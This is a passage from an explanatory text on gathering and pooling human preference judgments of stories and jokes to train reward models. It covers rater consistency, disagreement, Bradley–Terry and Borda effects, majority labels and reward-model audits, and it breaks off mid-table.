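For ordinary data collection, hiding the source is simpler, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did when they compared trained and general readers. People may still guess, especially if they have read a lot of AI text. The developer can ask people who they think wrote each story, but only after they have chosen. If their choices follow their guesses, suspicion may be affecting the labels. But people may also call a story AI-written because they disliked it, so this check can't prove that the guess came first.

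### Jokes, company and status

People often hear jokes in company, where they can infer from laughter what others think, much as they can from a download count. The music and voting experiments make it plausible that laughter would change people's ratings of a joke, but they don't show by how much. Laughing together may also be enjoyable in a way that reading a number isn't.

Status can affect how people judge jokes that have a target. Meaney and colleagues describe an experiment by Knegtmans and colleagues in which participants put into a state of high social power found jokes about other people funnier and less offensive. Meaney and colleagues mention only the direction of the effect, so their description can't be used to predict how far it would shift a reward model. The effect is still a reason to be careful about who judges such jokes together. An assessor whose manager is in the room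 may be reluctant to admit finding a joke about the manager funny, or a joke about the cleaning staff unfunny.

To find out how much company affects its own jokes, a developer could randomly assign some people to judge them alone and others to judge them in groups. The number of groups then matters more than the number of people, because everyone in a room hears the same laughter. If *n* people judge in groups of *m*, and the ratings of two people in the same room correlate at ρ because of the shared setting, they provide about as much information as

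$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With 40 people in five groups of eight and a correlation of 0.3, that is only about 13. One loud person could also affect a whole room, so eight groups of five would be a better use of the same 40 people. Salganik and colleagues needed thousands of participants for the same reason, since each world of 700 people gave them only one outcome per song.

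### Setting up a private judgment

For most training data, the simplest arrangement is for each assessor to judge an assigned pair of stories alone, without seeing votes, author names or AI labels. Assessors can discuss the pair after everyone has recorded a choice, and the developer can store any revised choices separately.

The order of the stories should also be random. Suppose the letters story has a real advantage of 0.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and being shown first adds another 0.5. It wins 71% of the time if it always comes first and 48% if it always comes second. Showing it first to half of the assessors gives an average of 59%, very close to the 60% it would get without any effect of position. Randomizing the order also works without an estimate of how large the effect is. Fein and colleagues took the same precaution with language models, testing the untrained judges with the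 stories in both orders.

These controls make the labels less representative of ordinary reading when the real audience reads socially. A reader may find a joke mildly amusing alone and hilarious among friends, and a story may appeal to a forum partly because people want to argue about its ending. Private judgments can miss such qualities. Paying people to read assigned stories also removes their choice of what to read, so the labels won't show whether anyone would have opened a story with a dull first line.

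Even so, private judgments are a sensible starting point for a social product. In the music experiments, songs that people liked without seeing popularity counts also tended to do better when the counts were visible. A song's success in any one world depended partly on chance, and a reward model trained on that world's totals would learn some of that chance as if it were taste. Salganik and Watts point out that popularity counts help individuals choose but become less informative about what people like once people rely on them.

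If the product is meant to be enjoyed in company, the developer can collect a second set of judgments from several small groups that have no contact with each other. A joke that is rated higher in most groups than it was in private probably benefits from company. If it does well in only one group, the cause may be one member's infectious laugh.

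## Separating differences of taste from careless or unstable ratings

Private judgments stop assessors from influencing one another, but Ruth and Tomas will still disagree about some stories. A developer would want to keep disagreements that come from taste and remove or discount those that come from carelessness or unsettled preferences. Kappa doesn't distinguish between these causes, so the developer needs other checks.

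### Two datasets with the same kappa

Suppose a developer hires two large panels to choose between stories with a twist and quiet ones. On the random panel, everyone clicks without reading. On the divided panel, half the people like twists and half like quiet stories, and each person picks the kind they like 90% of the time.

Two people on the random panel agree half the time. On the divided panel, two people who share a taste agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two people with opposite tastes agree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Both kinds of pair are equally common, so the average agreement is also 50%.

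| | Random panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Twist wins | 50% | 50% |
| Two people agree | 50% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0 |
| One person repeats their own earlier choice | 50% | 82% |

Only the last row tells the panels apart, and the developer can't fill it in without asking people some questions twice.

### Asking the same person again

In a repeat test, people judge some pairs a second time without seeing their earlier answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one for choices between chatbot answers. Ten people came back after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person picks their own favorite with probability *q*, then

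$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.68$$

which gives *q* = 0.8. (This ignores ties, which the form allowed.) A reward model that knew everyone's taste perfectly would then match only about 80% of the labels, and two people with identical tastes would agree on only 68% of pairs. With so few people, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

People were less consistent when they had called an answer only "slightly better", so the researchers used only the "much better" choices to test their models. That is sensible for a test, but a developer should hesitate to leave the "slightly better" choices out of training data. If Ruth finds two stories almost equally good, she will choose differently on different days, and a Bradley–Terry model trained on both choices will correctly give the stories similar scores. It is more worrying if she reverses a choice she felt strongly about.

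Some of the repeated comparisons should show the two stories in reverse order. A rater who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same and perfectly inconsistent if it is reversed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a test with reversed pairs, in which people rated how similar two texts were. They gave exactly the same overall rating in only 16 of 24 cases, but the average change was just a third of a point on a five-point scale. Checks on ratings should therefore consider the size of the changes as well as their number.

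People's standards may change over longer periods. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. About three months later, the experts rescored some of the proposals. They gave the same score in 37.5% of cases, a score one point higher in 37.5% and one point lower in 25%. The researchers don't report the number of cases, but it could have been as few as eight, since all three percentages are multiples of one eighth.

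Lin and colleagues interpret these changes as a drift in the experts' standards, but a single repeat can't distinguish drift from ordinary day-to-day variation. To tell them apart, a developer could repeat some questions after a week and others after three months. If people make the same choice 80% of the time after a week but only 65% of the time after three months, their standards have probably changed.

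*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In the paper's example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats are enough for a rough screen, but too few to rank the people who pass it by how reliable they are. With a pass mark of 14 out of 20, about 6% of random clickers would pass and about 5% of people on the divided panel would fail.

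The same paper examines unstable ratings in PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot replies. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person scored the same reply to the same message at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 of these to people having no real preference. For example, one person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed another 14 to preferences that people constructed on the spot. In one of these, someone scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

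These causes are the researchers' interpretations of the text and scores. They selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how common instability is. The constructed preferences are probably the most relevant to fiction. Ruth may think mainly about the plot on Monday and the prose on Friday, and pick a different story each time without being careless.

### Questions with an obvious answer

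A developer can find out whether someone with unstable answers is careless or undecided by including a few items that any attentive person would answer the same way. If people are comparing two versions of a story, one version could have its paragraphs scrambled or break off mid-sentence. The similarity study used pairs of identical texts, and people gave them the highest similarity rating in 46 of 48 cases. Identical texts can't be used to check preference judgments, because neither choice would be wrong.

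A question that checks for careless ratings must have an answer that is obvious to people of every taste. If assessors have to prefer a tightly plotted story to a plotless one, the check will exclude readers who like plotless stories. Garimella and colleagues may have made a similar mistake by requiring their judges to find certain stories funny.

These checks can remove a lot of data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete responses, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Passing an attention check doesn't prove that someone read the harder pairs carefully, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies remain even among people who pass.

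### Several judgments of the same pair

Once the developer has reason to trust most of the assessors individually, the next step is to see where they disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual judgments behind two datasets of chatbot responses. Four people judged each pair of responses in MultiPref, and three to five judged each pair in HelpSteer2.

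The researchers counted a pair as divergent if people preferred different responses, unless everybody had only a slight preference or none. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divergent, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2 and over 30% across both. Weighted versions of kappa, which treat large disagreements as worse than small ones, were 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one person considered the first response significantly better and at least one other person considered the second significantly better.

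Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divergent pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten types. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
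| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than assessors' mistakes. This is plausible, but their method can't establish it, because they inferred the causes from the responses and their analysis included no repeat test. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so a random click can easily look like a disagreement about length. Three of the researchers also checked the categories on 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6.

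The figures for aesthetic taste would probably be higher in a dataset of stories, because this one contained general chatbot requests. Only some of them were creative, such as one for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky".

### Asking for reasons

Assessors' explanations can reveal that they understand the question differently, which the other checks miss. Suppose Ruth takes "the better story" to mean the more enjoyable one, and Tomas takes it to mean the more skillfully written one. Both can pass every repeat test and still disagree, even if they enjoy the same stories and admire the same prose. The developer should then rewrite the question instead of treating their answers as opposite tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 assessors to find out how they understand the criteria.

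Small changes in a question's wording might also affect ratings. In a small survey by the same researchers, about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores when the wording changed slightly, for instance from how much they "like" an answer to how much they "prefer" it. Some of them might have given different scores even with identical wording.

People's stated reasons are not always a good guide to their choices. Lin and colleagues tried to make an 8-billion-parameter language model imitate the scores of each of nine experts by editing it with information about that expert. Adding the expert's stated criteria to a description of their background lowered accuracy for seven experts and raised it for one. When examples of the expert's reasoning were also added, accuracy was again below the background-only result for seven of the nine.

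The experts wrote down their criteria after the original scoring, so they may have described standards that had changed since then or that they had never quite applied. The editing method may also have used the criteria poorly. Developers should ask raters to explain each choice in a sentence or two immediately after making it, and treat the answers as clues to what people disagree about rather than complete explanations.

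### Splitting the variation

With several people per pair and some repeats, a developer can estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. Let *y* be 1 if person *p* picks the twist in pair *i* on occasion *t*, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$y_{pit} = \mu + a_i + b_p + c_{pi} + e_{pit}$$

where μ is the overall average. The item term *a* shows how much a particular pair favors the twist among people in general, and the person term *b* shows how much someone favors twists in general. The term *c* is that person's particular reaction to that pair, and *e* is the noise that changes from one occasion to the next.

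On both invented panels, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each person on the divided panel picks the twist with probability 0.9 or 0.1, which is 0.4 above or below the average of 0.5. The person variance is therefore 0.4² = 0.16, or 64% of the total, and the remaining 0.09 is noise. On the random panel, all 0.25 is noise.

This calculation depends on the developer knowing that twists divide people. If the developer had labeled the stories in each pair A and B at random, nobody would favor A overall, and the 0.16 would move from the person term to *c*. Without repeats, the developer can't separate *c* from *e*, so a steady taste would look like noise. Comparing assessors two at a time would still help if they had judged many of the same pairs, because any two people on the divided panel would agree on either 82% or 18% of them. The developer would need repeats to detect a steady taste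 that nobody else on the panel shares.

### Seven readers and sixty pairs

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate differences of taste from careless or unstable ratings when people judge stories. Seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments read 60 pairs of AI-written stories of about 500 words each. In every pair, one story came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and the other came from a model without that training. The students chose the better story overall and on five aspects of psychological depth, such as empathy and authenticity.

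Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.07 across the six questions and was 0.04 on the overall choice, where two readers agreed on just 51.9% of pairs. One reader picked the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another only 36.7%. The researchers call a majority vote under such conditions a "fragile artifact" of whoever happens to be in the sample. The Spearman–Brown formula supports this, since it predicts a correlation of about 0.22 between the overall verdicts of two separate panels of seven.

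The reasoning models' win rate over all 60 pairs depended little on any one reader. Leaving one out changed it by at most 4.1 percentage points. But a reward model learns from the labels of individual pairs, and many of those labels could change with a different panel.

The researchers believe the disagreement reflects real differences in what readers value. For six of the seven readers, the overall choice closely followed the choice on at least one aspect of depth, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.83, which random answers would not produce. But a reader who picked a story on a whim and then chose the same story for most of the other questions would show the same pattern. The fastest reader typically took 108 seconds to read about 1,000 words and answer six questions. The researchers kept this reader's answers, partly because the reader had professional experience and worked at a steady pace.

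They also fitted models with separate terms for readers and pairs, and the median variances were 0.38 for readers and 0.28 for pairs. These models fix the leftover variance at about 3.29, so readers account for roughly 10% of the variation and pairs for 7%. The other 83% combines noise with individual readers' reactions to particular pairs. No reader saw the same pair twice, so it is impossible to tell how much of that 83% was taste.

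### What a filter removes

A developer who finds inconsistent assessors may want to drop them. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, doing this changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers didn't identify inconsistent people with a repeat test. They grouped different prompts into themes and calculated, for each person and theme,

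$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the person's ratings}}$$

Under this measure, a rater looks inconsistent on theft if they rate a question about shoplifting at 10 and one about robbing a pensioner at 90, but consistent if they rate every question about theft at 90 and vary more on other subjects.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The researchers say that filtering shifts the mean by that much, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

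The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and compared their majority labels with those of panels drawn from all raters. The labels changed for 17 prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half of raters and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The 18.6% might refer to the 17 changes alone, out of about 91 prompts, or to all 28 changes, out of about 150.

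Ghafouri and colleagues take the results as evidence that unstable ratings bias the labels toward leniency. But the filter may instead be removing people who judge case by case and are more lenient than people who condemn a whole theme. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the inconsistency scores, but the filter could still remove a point of view. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

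Filtering raters by how often they agree with others is riskier still. Suppose 80% of a panel likes twists and 20% likes quiet stories, each person picks their favorite kind 90% of the time, and a few people who click at random have joined. The people who like twists match the majority choice on about 90% of pairs, the random clickers on 50%, and the people who like quiet stories on only 10%. A developer who removes those who agree least will remove the whole minority before any of the clickers.

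Keeping all the careless answers would also hurt the minority. If a third of each group's answers were random clicks, a 90% preference would appear as 77%, and the fitted score difference would fall from 2.20 to 1.19. Each group would then need more than twice as many labels to show its preference as clearly, which would be hardest for small groups because they have the fewest labels.

A developer can avoid most of this conflict by filtering raters on how they answer repeated and obvious items instead of how often they agree with others. The people who like quiet stories would usually pass, and most of the careless clickers would fail. The pass mark should be low, because a high one would favor people with simple tastes. Someone who always picks the longer story is consistent, while a reader who enjoys many kinds of story will find more pairs close and change their mind more often.

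The developer should also compare the results before and after filtering. Random clicks pull every win rate toward 50%, so removing them should move the rates away from 50%. If quiet stories won 40% of choices before the filter and 48% after it, the filter probably removed people who preferred twists.

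## Fitting one reward model to people who disagree

Suppose a developer has filtered out careless raters, and the rest disagree because their tastes differ. A standard Bradley–Terry model gives each story only one score, so it can't represent conflicting tastes. It fits a compromise that depends on how many labels came from raters with each taste.

### How the mix of assessors sets the score

Let X be the story with the letters and Y the quiet one. Readers in group 1 prefer X with probability 0.9, and readers in group 2 prefer it with probability 0.2. If group 1 supplies a share *w* of the labels, X wins a share

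$$p = 0.9w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.2 + 0.7w$$

of the comparisons, and the best-fitting score difference is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

| Labels from group 1 | X wins | Score of X minus score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | +2.20 |
| 60% | 62% | +0.49 |
| 43% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 41% | −0.36 |
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |

A policy trained on the 60% pool would learn to write stories like X, and one trained on the 30% pool, stories like Y. The ranking of X and Y flips at about 43%, although nobody's taste has changed.

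The pooled difference isn't the weighted average of the two groups' differences either. When group 1 supplies 40% of the labels, that average is 0.4 × 2.20 − 0.6 × 1.39, or about +0.05, which slightly favors X. But X wins only 48% of the comparisons, so the pooled difference is −0.08, which favors Y. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes a pooled reward as the preferences of a "mythical" user. When group 1 supplies 60% of the labels, this user picks X 62% of the time, while real readers pick it 90% of the time in group 1 and 20% in group 2.

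Pooling also limits how accurate a reward model can be. In the 60% pool, even perfectly fitted scores match only 62% of the labels. A model given each reader's group could match 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 86%.

Existing reward models struggle with subjective requests. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 10,794 votes on chatbot answers to creative and everyday requests. Seven existing reward models agreed with the voters 60% to 69% of the time on average. The researchers also had GPT-4o suggest criteria that could justify choosing either answer. When they sorted the criteria into two clusters by meaning, the clusters were unrelated to which answer had won. This is weak evidence of conflicting preferences, because sorting by meaning may just group criteria by subject, but the researchers also found direct conflicts,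 such as some users wanting long answers and others short ones.

Assessors who follow different instructions can give conflicting labels, just as assessors with different tastes can. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained one reward model on labels for helpfulness, another on labels for harmlessness and a third on both. They tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%. GPT-3.5 supplied many of the labels, so the experiment is better evidence about mixing two standards than about disagreement between people.

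### Why a compromise joke can win

With three or more outputs, the ranking also depends on which others each output is compared with. Suppose 60% of assessors rank three jokes A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always picks the joke they rank higher, and the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair.

| Joke | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
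|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | +0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Suppose 60% of people rank three outputs A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons gives B the top score, although most people prefer A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such a model always ranks outputs by their average win rate when the developer compares all pairs equally often, has unlimited data and lets the model assign any scores. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. With three candidates, it gives a voter's first choice 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. Here A averages 1.2 points, B 1.4 and C 0.4, which is twice their average win rates.

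The reason lies in how training minimizes the loss. At the minimum, a small change to any one score has no effect on the loss, which gives an equation for each output *i*:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons in which *i* actually beats *j*, and the left side adds up the win rates that the model predicts. The model therefore has to get each joke's average win rate right, but it can get individual pairs wrong. In this example, it predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and beats C 82% of the time. The true figures are 40% and 100%, so the two errors cancel out in B's average. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the jokes by their average win rates.

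*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) derives similar equations with an extra term that discourages very large scores. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof of the ranking result without that term.

An app that shows everyone the same joke could reasonably choose B, because everybody ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. But a developer who takes the scores to show majority preference will wrongly conclude that most people prefer B to A.

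The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If slightly more than a third of A's fans claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 60% and A would come first. Hired assessors have little to gain from this, but fans voting on a public website might try it.

Every other voting rule has problems too. In his lecture on preference data, Lambert cites economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Developers who pool preferences with the standard loss are already choosing a rule, and they can choose a different one whose faults matter less for their product.

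### Changing the comparisons

B wins only because the dataset includes C, a joke that nobody ranks first. If the developer drops C, only the comparison of A and B remains, and A leads by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Adding near-copies of a joke can also change the winner. Suppose the model that writes the jokes produces three rewordings of B, and assessors like all four versions equally. Each version wins 40% of its comparisons with A, 50% with each other version and 100% with C, for an average of 58%. A still wins 60% against every other joke, so it now comes first, even though the assessors' preferences haven't changed.

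Procaccia and colleagues produced a similar reversal with descriptions of Paris. They had GPT-4o-mini write the descriptions and play three types of assessor, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave descriptions of romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies to the dataset, descriptions of art scored highest. When they gave less weight to descriptions that closely resembled many others, the scores were about the same with or without the near-copies. They built this example to illustrate the problem, so it can't show how often near-copies change a reward in practice. One likely source of near-copies would be a policy that keeps writing stories with the same few plots.

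In most real datasets, assessors compare a story only with others written for the same prompt, often just once, and the network must estimate its score from similar stories. The Borda result therefore shows what pooling tends to do, but a developer can't rely on it to predict the exact ranking. The ranking also depends on which stories are paired. If the dataset mostly pairs stories with letters against dull stories, and quiet stories against excellent ones, the model will overrate the stories with letters.

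### Weak and strong preferences

A person's choice between two jokes, A and B, doesn't show how strongly they prefer one to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with two invented populations. In the first, half the people rate B 3 points above A and the other half rate it 1 point below, so B is better by 1 point on average. In the second, half rate B 1 point above A and the other half rate it 3 points below, so B is worse by 1 point on average. If everyone picks the joke they like more, both populations split evenly. No method that uses only these choices can determine which joke gives people more pleasure on average.

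People aren't perfectly consistent, and this helps a little, because someone with a strong preference will reverse it less often. With enough repeated choices from each person, a developer could work out how strong everyone's preferences are. Single choices from many people also carry some of this information, but not enough to guarantee the highest average satisfaction. Gölz and colleagues studied what is possible with one comparison per person when everyone follows their own Bradley–Terry model. They measured distortion, which is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction that a method delivers. Let *g* be the largest score difference that one person can have between two outputs. Even with unlimited data, every method has a distortion of at least

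$$\frac{g}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-g}}{1-e^{-g}}$$

for some populations. With *g* = 5, people with the strongest preferences pick their favorite 99% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. An ordinary pooled reward can do about twice as badly when *g* is large. If the developer also limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, the worst case gets much worse and depends on how the developer chose the pairs. In their analysis, the same results apply to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

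These are worst cases, and a typical set of readers may lose far less. Giving strong feelings more weight is also not always desirable, since a few people who hate a harmless joke could then overrule everyone who mildly enjoys it.

### Majority labels

A developer who collects several judgments of each pair may clean the data by keeping only the majority's choice. This changes the size of the score differences and sometimes their order.

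In a dataset of many pairs like X and Y from the 60% pool, where X wins 62% of individual judgments, the fitted reward difference is 0.49 if the developer keeps every judgment. If the developer keeps only the majority vote of five randomly chosen assessors, X wins about 72% of the time and the difference rises to 0.93. With 101 assessors, X wins about 99% of the time and the difference is about 5. A modest preference then produces the reward difference of a nearly unanimous one, which pushes the policy more strongly toward X.

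Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, studied this effect in a model where all assessors share one standard and differ only by chance. Training on the majority of *m* labels inflated the scores roughly in proportion to √*m*, while training on all the labels kept them at the right size. Majority labels also led to more classification errors in their experiments on two real datasets and a partly simulated one. In their theory, however, majority labels are more robust when the assumed formula for how people choose is wrong. That could matter for stories, but the model has no groups with opposite tastes, so it doesn't show that majority labels would represent such groups well.

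Majority labels can change which of the three jokes wins. If each label is the majority vote of a five-person panel, A wins about 68% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins about 32% against A and all of them against C, for an average of 66%, so A comes first. With very large panels, A wins every comparison, so the reward would be the same whether 40% of people disliked A or only 1% did.

### One judgment per pair

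*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes collecting one judgment per pair as the convention. This doesn't distort the overall mix of preferences if the developer assigns each pair to a random assessor. Across many pairs like X and Y, 62% of the labels still favor X, and the fitted difference is still 0.49. But a single label doesn't show whether 62% or 99% of readers would agree with it. In this pool, 38% of the pairs get a label that most readers would reject. A large network that trains for too long can memorize those labels instead of learning the overall rate.

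Stories also have to be assigned to assessors at random. If Ruth judges every story about a piano and Tomas every story about a robbery, the reward model will learn her taste in piano stories and his taste in robbery stories. OpenAI took a smaller risk of this kind with InstructGPT by having one contractor label most of the comparisons for a prompt.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested a reward model trained on ordinary binary labels. Three people read 150 pairs of answers and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each one. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and at 0.57 for prompts with several acceptable ones. Part of the gap arose because more of the open-ended prompts came from datasets the model hadn't trained on. Among prompts from familiar datasets, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69. The test had only 44 prompts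 with one correct answer, and the three people were guessing at other people's preferences, so the exact figures are uncertain. The experiment also didn't compare single judgments with multiple ones, so it can't show that single judgments caused the gap.

A developer who can afford 5,000 judgments can collect one for each of 5,000 pairs of stories or five for each of 1,000 pairs. Collecting one per pair covers more stories, which helps the reward model handle unfamiliar ones. A sensible compromise is to collect one judgment for most pairs and several for a random sample, so that the developer can measure disagreement.

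### Assessors who supply many labels

Pooling counts labels, not people. If assessor *j* supplies *nⱼ* labels and prefers X with probability *pⱼ*, X wins a share

$$p = \frac{\sum_j n_j p_j}{\sum_j n_j}$$

of the comparisons. Suppose the developer hires six people from group 1 and four from group 2. If each supplies 100 labels, X wins 62% of the time. But if the people in group 1 supply 50 labels each and those in group 2 supply 175 each, group 1 provides only 30% of the labels. X then wins 41% of the time, and Y gets the higher score, although most of the assessors prefer X. When Siththaranjan and colleagues connect pooled learning to a Borda count of people's rankings, they assume that every assessor is equally likely to supply each label.

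A reward model can give some assessors' preferences more weight without anyone planning it. Developers often pay by the comparison, and fast readers then supply more labels. If fast readers also tend to like simple stories, the reward model will score simple stories higher than the assessors as a group would.

A few prolific assessors also make the result less reliable. As a sample of people's tastes, unequal contributors are worth about as much as

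$$\frac{\left(\sum_j n_j\right)^2}{\sum_j n_j^2}$$

people who contribute equally. If one person supplies 500 labels and 50 others supply 10 each, the 51 assessors are worth only about four. The developer can limit the number of labels per person or divide the weight of each label by the number that person supplied, but both require a record of who made each judgment.

### The same pool with a right answer

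Now replace the stories with two answers to 17 × 24, only one of which is 408. Careful assessors pick the correct answer 90% of the time, and the rest guess. If careful assessors supply a share *w* of the labels, the correct answer wins

$$p = 0.9w + 0.5(1-w) = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

of the comparisons. With *w* = 0.3, it wins 62% of the time and leads by 0.49, exactly like story X in the 60% pool. If careful assessors supply only 10% of the labels, the lead shrinks to 0.16, but the correct answer still has the higher score. Guessing can't reverse the order, because guesses favor neither answer. Group 2 could reverse the order of the stories because its members chose Y on purpose.

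Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that pooled scores rank outputs by their average ratings if people's ratings vary around those averages independently and with the same distribution for every output. Tastes that divide readers over particular kinds of story don't meet this condition.

Errors that favor one kind of answer, such as confident ones, can still reverse the ranking of answers on a verifiable task, but anyone can detect these errors by checking the answers.

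Majority votes also mean something different when there is a right answer. Suppose five independent assessors, each right 80% of the time, vote four to one for 408, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The probability that 408 is correct is

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 0.985$$

so the 80% vote share understates how sure the developer can be. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found that majority voting does tend to be underconfident, while methods that model the assessors tend to be overconfident. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out how much noise a majority vote can tolerate and still be the best way to recover the true label. With stories, a four-to-one vote has no hidden truth to recover, and 80% is simply a rough estimate of how many readers agree.

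### When pooling makes sense

Pooling is easy to set up because the developer needs only one model and one loss, and doesn't have to know who made each judgment or even how many assessors there were. When each person has supplied only one anonymous comparison, the developer can't sort people by taste anyway.

Pooling also makes better use of scarce labels. With 5,000 independent judgments, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 1.4 percentage points. A group that supplied 10% of them has only 500, and its margin is 4.4 points. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that the data needed to serve every group well grows in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. Overlapping groups make separate models even harder to train, since eight yes-or-no traits can divide readers into up to 256 groups.

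A product that gives everyone the same output has to compromise between their preferences. If a magazine sends every subscriber the same story, an editor with a separate score for each group would still have to decide how to weigh them. A pooled reward gives each story a single score, which can be a good guide if the labels reflect the mix of subscribers and the pairs reflect the stories the magazine might publish.

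Pooling can do more harm in products that can give different people different outputs. Brodkey and colleagues tested this by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. They compared a method that uses group membership with one that learns a single mix of coffees for everyone. In the group that each method served worst, the average distortion was 1.08 with the group-based method and 1.28 with the pooled one. A distortion of 1.28 means that the best fixed mix for that group would have given people about 28% more satisfaction than the pooled mix did. However, the pooled method wasn't a standard reward model, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing a story.

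## Testing what the reward model has inherited and from whom

A reward model's score for a story doesn't show whose taste it reflects. Before training a policy on the reward model, a developer can audit it by measuring how often it agrees with people on pairs that have no right answer, comparing that agreement across groups of readers, and tracing any bias to its source. The source may be the assessors, the texts they compared, or the base model, which is the language model the reward model was built from.

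### Accuracy when neither text is wrong

Many tests of reward models include answers that contain factual errors or unsafe content, or that ignore instructions. A model can score well on these tests by detecting such faults, even if it is poor at judging what makes a story good. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test designed so that the answers differ only in matters of taste.

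The dataset has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts in 51 categories, including fantasy stories, poems, advertisements and meeting minutes. The team first discarded about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained assessors, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored texts from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative. The team kept a pair only if at least two of three assessors agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths weren't very different.

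The table shows how often reward models preferred the same text as the assessors. The scoring models output a single number, and the generative models write out their reasoning before choosing a text.

| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four scoring models, average | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (generative) | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (generative) | 62.5% | 62.6% |
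| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (generative) | 81.8% | 73.3% |

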